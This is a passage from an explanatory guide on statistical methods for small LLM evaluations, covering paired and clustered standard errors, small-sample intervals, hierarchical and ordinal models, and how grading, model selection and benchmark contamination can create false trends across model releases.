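Subtracting one model's score from the other's on each prompt cancels prompt difficulty and the grader's severity. The model-by-prompt, response, grader-by-response and re-grade components remain. They total 0.70 and count twice, once for each model, so the variance of the differences is 1.40 and the standard error of the average difference is √(1.40/10), or 0.37. Treating the two averages as independent would give √(0.11 + 0.11), or 0.47.

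Readers can calculate the paired figure for someone else's study if it reports each model's standard error and the correlation between the two models' scores across prompts. Miller gives the formula:

paired variance = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × correlation

In the invented study the correlation is 0.40/1.10, or 0.36, and the formula again gives 0.37.

Pairing helps more when two models succeed and fail on the same questions. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether compressing a model to make it cheaper to run also makes it less accurate. The original and the compressed version typically get different results on only about 10% of questions. At 50% accuracy, ignoring the pairing would overstate the standard error by a factor of about 2.2, compared with 1.25 in the invented study.

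The paired standard error misses the grader-by-model effect, which shifts all ten differences equally and so doesn't change their spread.

### The oldest model against the newest

Whether the lead of 0.8 points could be chance depends on what the interval allows for:

| Method | Standard error | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate averages, normal interval | 0.47 | −0.12 to 1.72 |
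| Paired, normal interval | 0.37 | 0.07 to 1.53 |
| Paired, t interval | 0.37 | −0.05 to 1.65 |
| Paired, with the grader's leanings, normal interval | 0.49 | −0.16 to 1.76 |

Only the second interval excludes zero, and it is too narrow. Its multiplier of 1.96, from the normal distribution, is right if the author knows the true variance of the differences. Here the author has to estimate the variance from ten differences, and the estimate is sometimes much too small. The t distribution allows for this, and its multiplier for ten differences (nine degrees of freedom) is 2.26. If the differences are roughly normal, the interval with 1.96 contains the true value in about 92% of studies rather than 95%.

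The last row adds a variance of 0.10 for the grader's leanings toward the two models. Its standard error is the relevant one if the author wants to know which model experts in general would prefer. Without the added variance, even the t interval would contain the true lead in only about 88% of studies. The author can't estimate the 0.10 from one grader's scores and has to take it from elsewhere.

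Six models also make fifteen pairs. An author who picks a striking pair after seeing the results has to account for all fifteen, because some pair will usually look striking. This isn't necessary if the author decided in advance to compare the oldest model with the newest. If all six models were equally good, at least one pair would differ by 0.8 points or more in about 27% of studies, and in more than half once the grader's leanings are included. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error rate by fifteen, which raises the gap needed for significance to about 1.5 points.

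By Miller's planning formula, a real difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of being detected at the 5% level. With ten prompts, that is roughly 1.05 points, before accounting for the grader's biases. Detecting a difference of 0.3 points would take about 120 prompts.

### Fifty scores from ten prompts

Suppose the grader scores five traits of each response, such as accuracy and clarity, which gives fifty differences between Models A and F. These differences aren't independent, because an unusually good response often scores well on all five traits. The usual formula for the standard error assumes they are independent. If each trait's differences also have a variance of 1.40, the formula gives √(1.40/50), or 0.17, which is too small and makes the lead look much clearer than it is.

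Survey statisticians describe the loss with the design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of scores per group and *ρ* is the correlation between scores in the same group. If the differences on the five traits have a correlation of 0.6, the design effect is 3.4. The fifty differences then provide about as much information as fifteen independent ones, and the standard error is 0.31.

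As with repeated responses, the author can avoid the mistake by first averaging within each prompt, then applying the paired formula to the ten averages.

Clustered standard errors do this when groups differ in size. The author adds up each group's deviations from the overall average, squares each group's total, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of scores. If the deviations in a group tend to have the same sign, they build up instead of canceling. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks:

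| Benchmark | What forms a group | Ordinary | Clustered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions about one passage | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | One mathematics problem in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | Questions about one passage | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

DROP and RACE-H both ask several questions about each passage, but the adjustment for this is large for one benchmark and small for the other, so an author has to calculate it.

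Prompts can form groups too, which can make the average score less precise. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) had a small model solve mathematics problems made by filling templates with different names and numbers. The average over 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten problems came from each of ten templates. In the second case, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Grouping mattered much less for software tasks, where forty tasks from two repositories gave an average about as precise as 26 tasks chosen at random.

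Clustered methods are unreliable with few groups. When Qiu computed intervals by resampling whole templates, coverage rose only to 85% with ten templates. With two software repositories, the same method covered the true score 53% of the time. It never did so with one repository, because a single group contains no information about how groups differ. Widening the ordinary interval with a correlation from earlier data brought coverage to at least 93%. If the invented study's ten prompts were five versions of a question about burns and five of a question about sprains, the author would have only two groups and no good way to estimate the error from the study alone.

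### Why normal intervals fail on small tests

The usual interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent scores are approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how many scores this approximation needs. They simulated right-or-wrong tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, drawing each model's true accuracy uniformly at random between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the data many times, also contained the true value too rarely, as did paired and clustered normal intervals. Bowyer and colleagues advise against normal intervals with fewer than a few hundred questions.

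Much of the failure comes from perfect and zero scores, where the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a point. When accuracy is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a model gets all ten questions right or all ten wrong in 2 out of 11 tests, so coverage with ten questions can't exceed 82%. With 100 questions this happens in 2% of tests, which explains most of the shortfall from 95% to 92.5%. A t interval is reasonable for rubric averages near the middle of the scale, which are less prone to this problem, but not when nearly every response earns a 5.

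For right-or-wrong scores, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which calculates the uncertainty separately for each possible true accuracy. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution of how plausible each value was before the data, and updates it. For a model with ten right answers out of ten, the normal interval runs from 100% to 100%, the Wilson interval from 72% to 100%, and the Bayesian interval from 72% to 99.8% if the prior treats every accuracy as equally plausible. An author with a 1 to 5 rubric can use either method for the share of responses that score 4 or more.

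In the main simulations, Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same distribution that the Bayesian intervals for a single model use as a prior. This favored those intervals, because it guarantees that their coverage is correct on average. When the accuracies came from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were sometimes too wide but generally covered the true accuracy at least as often as the normal intervals did.

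### What hierarchical models add

A hierarchical model analyzes all the scores together, with a term for each source of variation. It treats related quantities, such as the six models' true averages, as draws from one distribution and estimates how spread out that distribution is. It then pulls each estimate toward the group's average, more strongly when the data are noisier. Statisticians call this partial pooling.

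In the invented study, the variance among the six averages is 0.11, of which only about 0.04 (36%) remains after subtracting noise. Partial pooling would therefore shrink Model F's lead over Model A from 0.8 points to about 0.29, which makes it less tempting to pick the most striking pair. But six averages are too few to estimate the true spread among models reliably. Assuming a true variance of 0.20 instead of 0.04 would shrink the lead only to 0.59. Pooling also can't remove the grader's biases.

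*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends Bayesian hierarchical models for AI evaluations. According to the paper, partial pooling gives stable estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, and researchers don't need to correct for multiple comparisons because the hierarchical model estimates everything at once. Both claims depend on suitable priors, and stable estimates can still be inaccurate. The paper's comparison of two LLMs uses a prior under which their overall accuracies typically differ by only a few percentage points. That example had thousands of questions, enough to outweigh a poor prior. With ten prompts, the prior could largely determine the result, so an author should show how the result changes under other reasonable priors.

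Under one of the framework's rules, Luettgau and colleagues conclude that two models perform equally well if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is unsafe for small studies, because having few data makes the intervals wide, and wide intervals overlap whether or not the models are equal. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a better test, in which the researcher decides in advance which differences are too small to matter and calls two things equivalent only if the whole interval for their difference lies within that range. If the range were 0.3 points either way, no interval in the table for Models A and F would come close to fitting inside it.

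Keller and colleagues used similar statistical models, without emphasizing priors, to analyze 22 language models on three benchmarks. Their estimates of performance on the wider universe of questions were close to plain averages but had narrower intervals. The extra precision came from extra assumptions, some of which researchers can check against the data. The analysis also separated variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. Language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging logical arguments, but they were more consistent across attempts on the table problems.

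The result of a small study can depend on an assumption about noise. If the author assumes that all six models' scores are equally noisy, the noise can be estimated from all sixty scores instead of ten differences. The t multiplier then falls from 2.26 to 2.01, and the interval for Model F's lead becomes 0.05 to 1.55, which excludes zero again. Ten scores per model are too few to tell whether the noise is equal.

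A hierarchical model can also overstate the sample size if it leaves out a term. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared the correctness of criticisms that GPT-5.2 and human reviewers made of scientific papers. With one average per paper, the difference between GPT-5.2 and the top-rated human had a p-value of 0.046, meaning that equally good reviewers would produce a gap at least that large 4.6% of the time. A hierarchical model of the individual criticisms gave a p-value below 0.001, which the study attributes to greater statistical power. However, the hierarchical model had a term for each paper but none for how well a given reviewer did on a given paper. If a reviewer does unusually well on some papers and unusually badly on others, the criticisms in one review aren't independent, and part of the apparent gain in power isn't real. In the invented study, the equivalent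 mistake would be to leave out the model-by-prompt effect.

With two or more graders, a hierarchical model can estimate each grader's leanings. Dubois and colleagues include one term for each grader's severity and another for each combination of grader and model being graded. The second term can matter. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), experts and four language models rated simulated counseling sessions, and the differences between the AI counselors depended on the grader for all five outcomes.

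### Treating a rating as a number

All these averages assume that the steps between ratings are equal. In *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, Syiem and Velloso (2026) argue against assuming this for single ratings. They cite earlier work in which the assumption produced false positives, missed real effects and even reversed which group had the higher average. In 94 papers on human-computer interaction, they found 527 tests on ratings that they could classify, and 319 of these assumed equal steps.

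An ordinal model doesn't assume that ratings are equally spaced. It treats quality as a hidden continuous scale, with cutpoints separating one rating from the next. In Syiem and Velloso's example, 10% of ratings are 1s and 15% are 2s. If hidden quality follows a standard normal distribution, the first cutpoint is at −1.28, with 10% of the distribution below it, and the second is at −0.67, with 25% below it. The gaps between cutpoints can differ, so moving from 4 to 5 may take a much larger improvement than moving from 3 to 4. The model then estimates how far apart two systems are on the hidden scale.

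The choice between an ordinary and an ordinal model often makes little difference when ratings use the whole scale. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) analyzed 1 to 5 ratings of labels with both. The ordinary model estimated that machine-written labels scored 0.47 points higher than human ones, and the ordinal model gave a 99% probability that they rated higher. *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026) cites low skew and few ratings at the ends of the scale as reasons to expect similar results. An ordinal model is more useful when many responses earn the top score, but on a five-point scale it requires estimating four cutpoints, and there are only twenty scores for Models A and F combined.

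Simpler tests make fewer assumptions but are less likely to detect a real difference. Suppose the ten differences between Models F and A are 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, −1 and −1. They average 0.8, and their variance is 1.29, slightly below the expected 1.40.

| Test | What it uses | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Average and spread | 0.026 |
| t | Average and spread, allowing for the estimated variance | 0.053 |
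| Permutation | Size and direction of each difference | 0.098 |
| Sign | Direction of each difference | 0.180 |

The permutation test starts from the hypothesis that the labels "A" and "F" are interchangeable on every prompt. Swapping them on a prompt reverses the sign of that prompt's difference, so ten differences allow 1,024 combinations of signs. In 100 of these, the average difference is at least 0.8 in either direction. The test doesn't assume a normal distribution, but it still treats the steps between ratings as equal.

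The sign test only counts which model scored higher on each prompt. Model F won seven prompts, lost two and tied one. Leaving out the tie, nine tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as seven to two 18% of the time. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided version for right-or-wrong scores, which is suitable when the only question is whether a model got worse. The sign test is the safest choice for someone who doubts that the rubric's scores are evenly spaced, but even without ties, Model F would have to win at least nine of the ten prompts to reach the 5% level.

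The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a common compromise, ranks the differences between paired ratings by size. Syiem and Velloso point out that it still assumes equal steps between adjacent ratings, because it subtracts the ratings before ranking the differences.

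## Claiming a trend across a few models

The invented study claims that newer models do better. Comparing Model F with Model A can't settle this claim, because it covers all six models and their order. In release order, the averages are 2.9, 3.3, 2.8, 3.4, 3.2 and 3.7, so the average falls in two of the five steps.

### Testing the slope and the order

The straight line that best fits the six averages rises by 0.12 points per release. Its uncertainty depends on how far the averages scatter around it:

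standard error of the slope = √(variance around the line / sum of squared distances of the release numbers from their mean)

The variance around the line is 0.071. The release numbers run from 1 to 6, and their squared distances from 3.5 add up to 17.5, so the standard error of the slope is √(0.071/17.5) = 0.064. Fitting the line to the six averages estimates two parameters, its height and slope, which leaves four degrees of freedom and a t multiplier of 2.78. The 95% interval for the slope is −0.05 to 0.30, and the p-value is 0.13.

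Measurement noise alone would produce a variance of 0.07 around the trend line, almost exactly the observed variance. The averages are therefore consistent with six models that improve steadily, but also with six equally good models. If the models were equally good, their averages would be spread at least this widely in about 17% of studies, or 47% once the grader's biases are included.

A permutation test on the order doesn't assume a straight line. The six models form fifteen pairs, and the newer model has the higher average in eleven of them. If release order had nothing to do with quality, all 720 possible orders of the six averages would be equally likely. In 98 of them (14%), the newer model would score higher in at least eleven pairs. A result significant at the 5% level would require thirteen. The 14% counts only rising orders, which is fair only if the author predicted a rise before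 seeing the scores. Counting equally strong declines as well raises it to 27%.

Both tests either assume the releases are evenly spaced or use only their order. If some came a month apart and others a year apart, the author should fit the line to the release dates instead.

### Why more prompts don't replace more models

With three models, a perfect rise happens by chance 1 time in 6, so no result can reach the 5% level. With four, it happens 1 time in 24, so a perfect rise just passes, provided the author predicted the direction. Sarkar had this problem when checking whether four models kept their order from one kind of prompt to another. The rank correlation was 0.80, but the p-value was 0.20. Counting all 24 possible orders raises the p-value to about 0.33, since a third of them have a correlation at least that far from zero.

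With a thousand prompts, each of the six averages would be very precise, but the permutation test would still give 98 in 720 if the models stayed in the same order. Models' scores also differ for reasons other than age, such as size, price and developer, and adding prompts doesn't average out those differences.

Suppose the models' true averages typically lie 0.3 points from the trend. Including the grader's leanings, the slope then has a standard error of 0.11 with ten prompts and 0.09 with unlimited prompts. Six more releases at the same pace would cut the standard error to 0.04 with ten prompts. Most of that gain comes from covering a longer period, because twelve models from the original period would only cut the standard error to 0.08. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) used 67 models from 27 release months to study whether models' responses are becoming more alike.

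### Why a non-significant slope doesn't mean no change

By the same planning formula as for two models, the true rise must be about 0.18 points per release to have an 80% chance of being detected. Including the grader-by-model effect raises this to 0.23, or more than a full point from Model A to Model F. These figures assume the noise is known. If it is estimated from the six averages, they rise to about 0.24 and 0.31.

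If the models improved by 0.12 points per release, a study like this would find a significant slope only about a third of the time, or a fifth of the time once the grader's leanings are included. So a non-significant result was likely whether or not the models were improving. The interval includes both a slight decline and a rise of 0.30 points per release, or 1.5 points over the whole series. Luettgau and colleagues therefore call a test that misses the threshold inconclusive. To claim that nothing changed, the author would need the whole interval to lie within a range defined in advance as negligible.

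*Probable but Not Valid* (2026) shows how much a p-value depends on the number of cases. It tested how well language models predict people's survey answers and compared releases within ten product lines. The newest release did worse in eight lines, better in one and the same in one (p = 0.04). In a narrower comparison, it did worse in five of the six lines that changed (p = 0.22). The share of changed lines that got worse was similar in both comparisons, 89% and 83%, so the second result hardly contradicts the first.

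The period can also be too short to show a trend. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found a trend over two years but no change across several models that one company released within a few months. It correctly says that the flat result is not evidence against the longer trend.

Small studies also exaggerate the trends they detect. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) cites this general problem as a reason to simulate a design before using it. With a standard error of 0.064, a slope must exceed 0.18 to be significant. If the true slope were 0.10, every significant estimate would be at least 75% too high.

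### False trends from the grading

A small p-value makes chance a less plausible explanation for a trend. It doesn't rule out other causes that changed along with release date, and adding prompts only makes a false trend from one of those causes look more certain.

**A grader who knows which model is newest** may expect more of it. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), false author labels changed language models' quality ratings by up to 12 percentage points, and the label "Claude" raised scores whichever model had written the text. *BiasScope* (2026) lists a bias closer to the author's problem, in which a grader rates the same text differently when told it is an improved version. However, revealing model names had only a small effect in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*.

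Hiding the models' names from the grader prevents the problem. If the grader has already scored everything with the names visible, they can wait until they have forgotten the details and then score thirty responses again with the names hidden. The author then subtracts the new scores from the old ones and fits a line to the differences. An upward slope suggests that knowing the names helped the newer models. Because the same person scored both times, their tastes cancel out, and the slope has a standard error of about 0.05. With a different person as the second grader, the standard error would be about 0.11, which is too high to detect anything but a very large bias.

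If the grader marks responses in release order, any drift in the grader's standards will look like a trend across models. A drift of half a point over the sixty responses would add 0.08 points per release, two thirds of the fitted slope. Marking all six responses to each prompt together would avoid this, and re-scoring some early responses at the end would reveal any drift.

**A language-model grader that changes midway** can distort the trend more. Some updates have moved average scores by the equivalent of half a point on a 1 to 5 scale. A shift of that size between Models C and D would add 0.13 points per release to the fitted slope, which is more than the slope itself. Grading all the responses again with one version of the grader fixes this.

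The same applies to any other change in the setup. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) points out that later models can look better because of better prompts, tools or graders. *ChatGPT-5.4 in health education* compares its scores with those from an earlier study of ChatGPT 3.5 and 4.0, and concludes that reliability appears to be "improving incrementally". That may well be true, but scores can also differ between two studies because their questions or graders differ.

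Authors can't always fix this by retesting the old models. The provider withdrew four of the eight models in Sarkar's ranking within ten weeks. If authors keep every response, one grader can score old and new models together later.

**A scale capped at 5** more often hides a trend than creates one. If models keep improving after most of their responses earn a 5, their average scores level off, and the author may report that progress has slowed. The author can check for this by counting each model's 5s. If the newest models have many, the author needs harder prompts before making claims about the pace of change.

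### False trends from the choice of models and prompts

Six models don't always provide six independent pieces of evidence about a trend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same company tend to make the same mistakes. In one collection, two related Llama models gave the same answer 97% of the time when both were wrong.

Suppose Models A to C came from one developer and D to F from another. If a developer's models typically score 0.3 points above or below the general average, that alone would produce a slope of about 0.11 points per release, upward or downward. The author can check for this by comparing each model only with others from the same developer. Models A to C decline by 0.05 points per release and D to F rise by 0.15, so the combined slope within developers is 0.05, less than half the original slope.

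Developers also sell small, cheap models alongside their flagships, and the mix can change over time. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers, such as the name of a tree, and measured how often each gave the same answers as the rest. Within the product lines of six large developers, later releases gave more conventional answers (p = 0.04). When Parikh compared small models only with small models and flagships only with flagships, the correlation with release order shrank from −0.27 to −0.12, and the p-value rose to 0.42. The trend may hold in some product lines, but the study doesn't support a general one.

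**Choosing models after seeing their scores** can create a trend where there is little or none. If the author of the invented study dropped Models C and E as minor releases, the remaining averages would be 2.9, 3.3, 3.4 and 3.7, which rise at every step and give an apparent p-value of 1 in 24. But when six models are in random order, there is a 29% chance that some four of them rise at every step. Choosing the starting point has a similar effect. Starting the series at Model C gives a slope of 0.25, twice the original.

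The author should write down the rule for including models before collecting responses, and list any release that the rule excludes. After the study, recalculating the trend with each model left out in turn shows how much it depends on any one model. In the invented study, the slope ranges from 0.07 without Model F to 0.16 without Model B. Parikh's trend became stronger without the Claude models (p = 0.005), but Parikh chose to exclude them after seeing the data and therefore labels this result exploratory.

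Models released after the analysis provide a better test. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) reports that newer models are less likely to agree when a user seeks agreement, and two models released during the study fit that trend. The study of readers mentioned above followed a rule, written in advance, to exclude such late additions from its pooled results and report them separately.

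**Familiar prompts** favor newer models if the prompts were published before those models were trained. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) cites an audit of Kimi K3.1 on a coding benchmark. In 23% of its attempts, the model stated rules that were in the hidden tests but not in its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. In the paper's own replication with the Pro version, this happened on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for Kimi K3. So a rise in scores from one version to the next could come partly from recall.

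The paper also looked for test questions that four other models could recite without having been shown them. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base had the highest average score, but fell to last place when recited questions counted as wrong. That scoring rule is harsh, because a model may be able to solve a question it has also memorized.

An author who writes new prompts and keeps them private mostly avoids this problem. For prompts that are already public, the author can write new versions with changed details and see whether the newest model's lead shrinks. A lower score on the new versions isn't enough to show the problem, since they may be harder for every model.

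### Two published trends

*Evaluating the role of large language models in supporting patient education* (Einspänner, Schwab and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o on 90 questions about radiology procedures. Each model answered every question five times. Two radiologists rated the medical side of the responses on a five-level scale, and two medical physicists rated the technical side. According to the paper, quality "improved with each model generation".

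This study is much larger than the invented one, and it shows a clear improvement from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4-turbo. For questions about CT scans, the radiologists rated GPT-4-turbo 1.23 points higher, with an interval of 0.97 to 1.49. The improvement from GPT-4-turbo to GPT-4o is less certain. The radiologists rated GPT-4o 1.28 points above GPT-3.5-turbo, so it gained only 0.05 over GPT-4-turbo. The physicists rated it 0.19 above GPT-4-turbo.

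Progress looks steadier when measured by the share of medical questions on which a model's median rating was at least 4. That share rose from 17% for GPT-3.5-turbo to 40% for GPT-4-turbo and 53% for GPT-4o. It counts only questions that reach the threshold and covers all the procedures, so it doesn't contradict the small gain for CT scans. Overall, both GPT-4 models did clearly better than GPT-3.5-turbo, and GPT-4o did better than GPT-4-turbo by an amount that depends on the measure. Results from three models from one company can't show that the next model will continue the rise.

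*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) makes a more ambitious claim that progress has sped up. It measures how well models plan machine-learning experiments on eight research tasks. Its main measure is the amount of computing a human expert needs to reach a given result, divided by the amount the model needs. For leading models, this ratio doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that.

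The paper found the December break by searching the data, which could easily have produced a false acceleration. To check for this, the paper ran the same search on 3,000 simulated series with no break, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 showed a break as strong as the real one. It also repeated the search each time it resampled the data, which widened the interval for the recent doubling time from 2.3–4.8 months to 1.7–5.0 months.

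The trend is based on seventeen models, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the interval for the doubling time accounts for the choice of tasks and runs but not the choice of models. The acceleration also depends on the measure. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much computing they used, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, and the test for a break gave a p-value of 0.12. The abstract says that this measure "shows no acceleration", but a non-significant test doesn't establish that. The evidence for acceleration is good for how efficiently these companies' models use computing on these tasks, but inconclusive for the quality of their final results.

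### How strongly to word the claim

The table lists five ways to describe the invented study's result, from weakest to strongest. Each claim must also meet the requirements for the weaker ones.

| Wording | What it needs | Result in the invented study |
|---|---|---|
| "The newer models' responses scored higher with this grader" | The scores themselves | True: 103 points for Models D to F, 90 for A to C |
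| "This grader would tend to score the newer of these six models higher on other prompts like these" | An interval for the slope that allows for other prompts and responses | Just short: −0.005 to 0.25 |
| "Experts would tend to score the newer of these six models higher" | Several graders, or an outside estimate of graders' leanings | Not shown: −0.04 to 0.29 |
| "Newer models tend to do better on prompts like these" | More models, chosen by a rule set in advance and drawn from several developers | Not shown |
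| "Models are improving" | Many kinds of unfamiliar prompts, evidence that the rubric measures what users need, and a longer period | Not shown |

The intervals in the second and third rows are narrower than the original −0.05 to 0.30 because they concern only these six models, which lets the author estimate the noise from all sixty scores instead of from six averages. However, the claim no longer applies to other models.

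Even a well-supported rise doesn't mean that every new model is better than the last. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested nine GPT models on factual knowledge and found that scores rose from 0.19 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.51 for GPT-5.5, with some declines along the way. In *OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 50.6% of attempts at game-programming tasks and the older Gemini 3 Flash passed 51.6%, a gap too small to say which is better. Even with 84 tasks and sixteen attempts at each, that study could distinguish only 15 of its 78 pairs of models after correction for multiple comparisons.

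The invented study could report: "With one grader and ten prompts, average scores rose by 0.12 points per release across six models (95% interval −0.05 to 0.30), so the data are compatible with a substantial improvement or with none."
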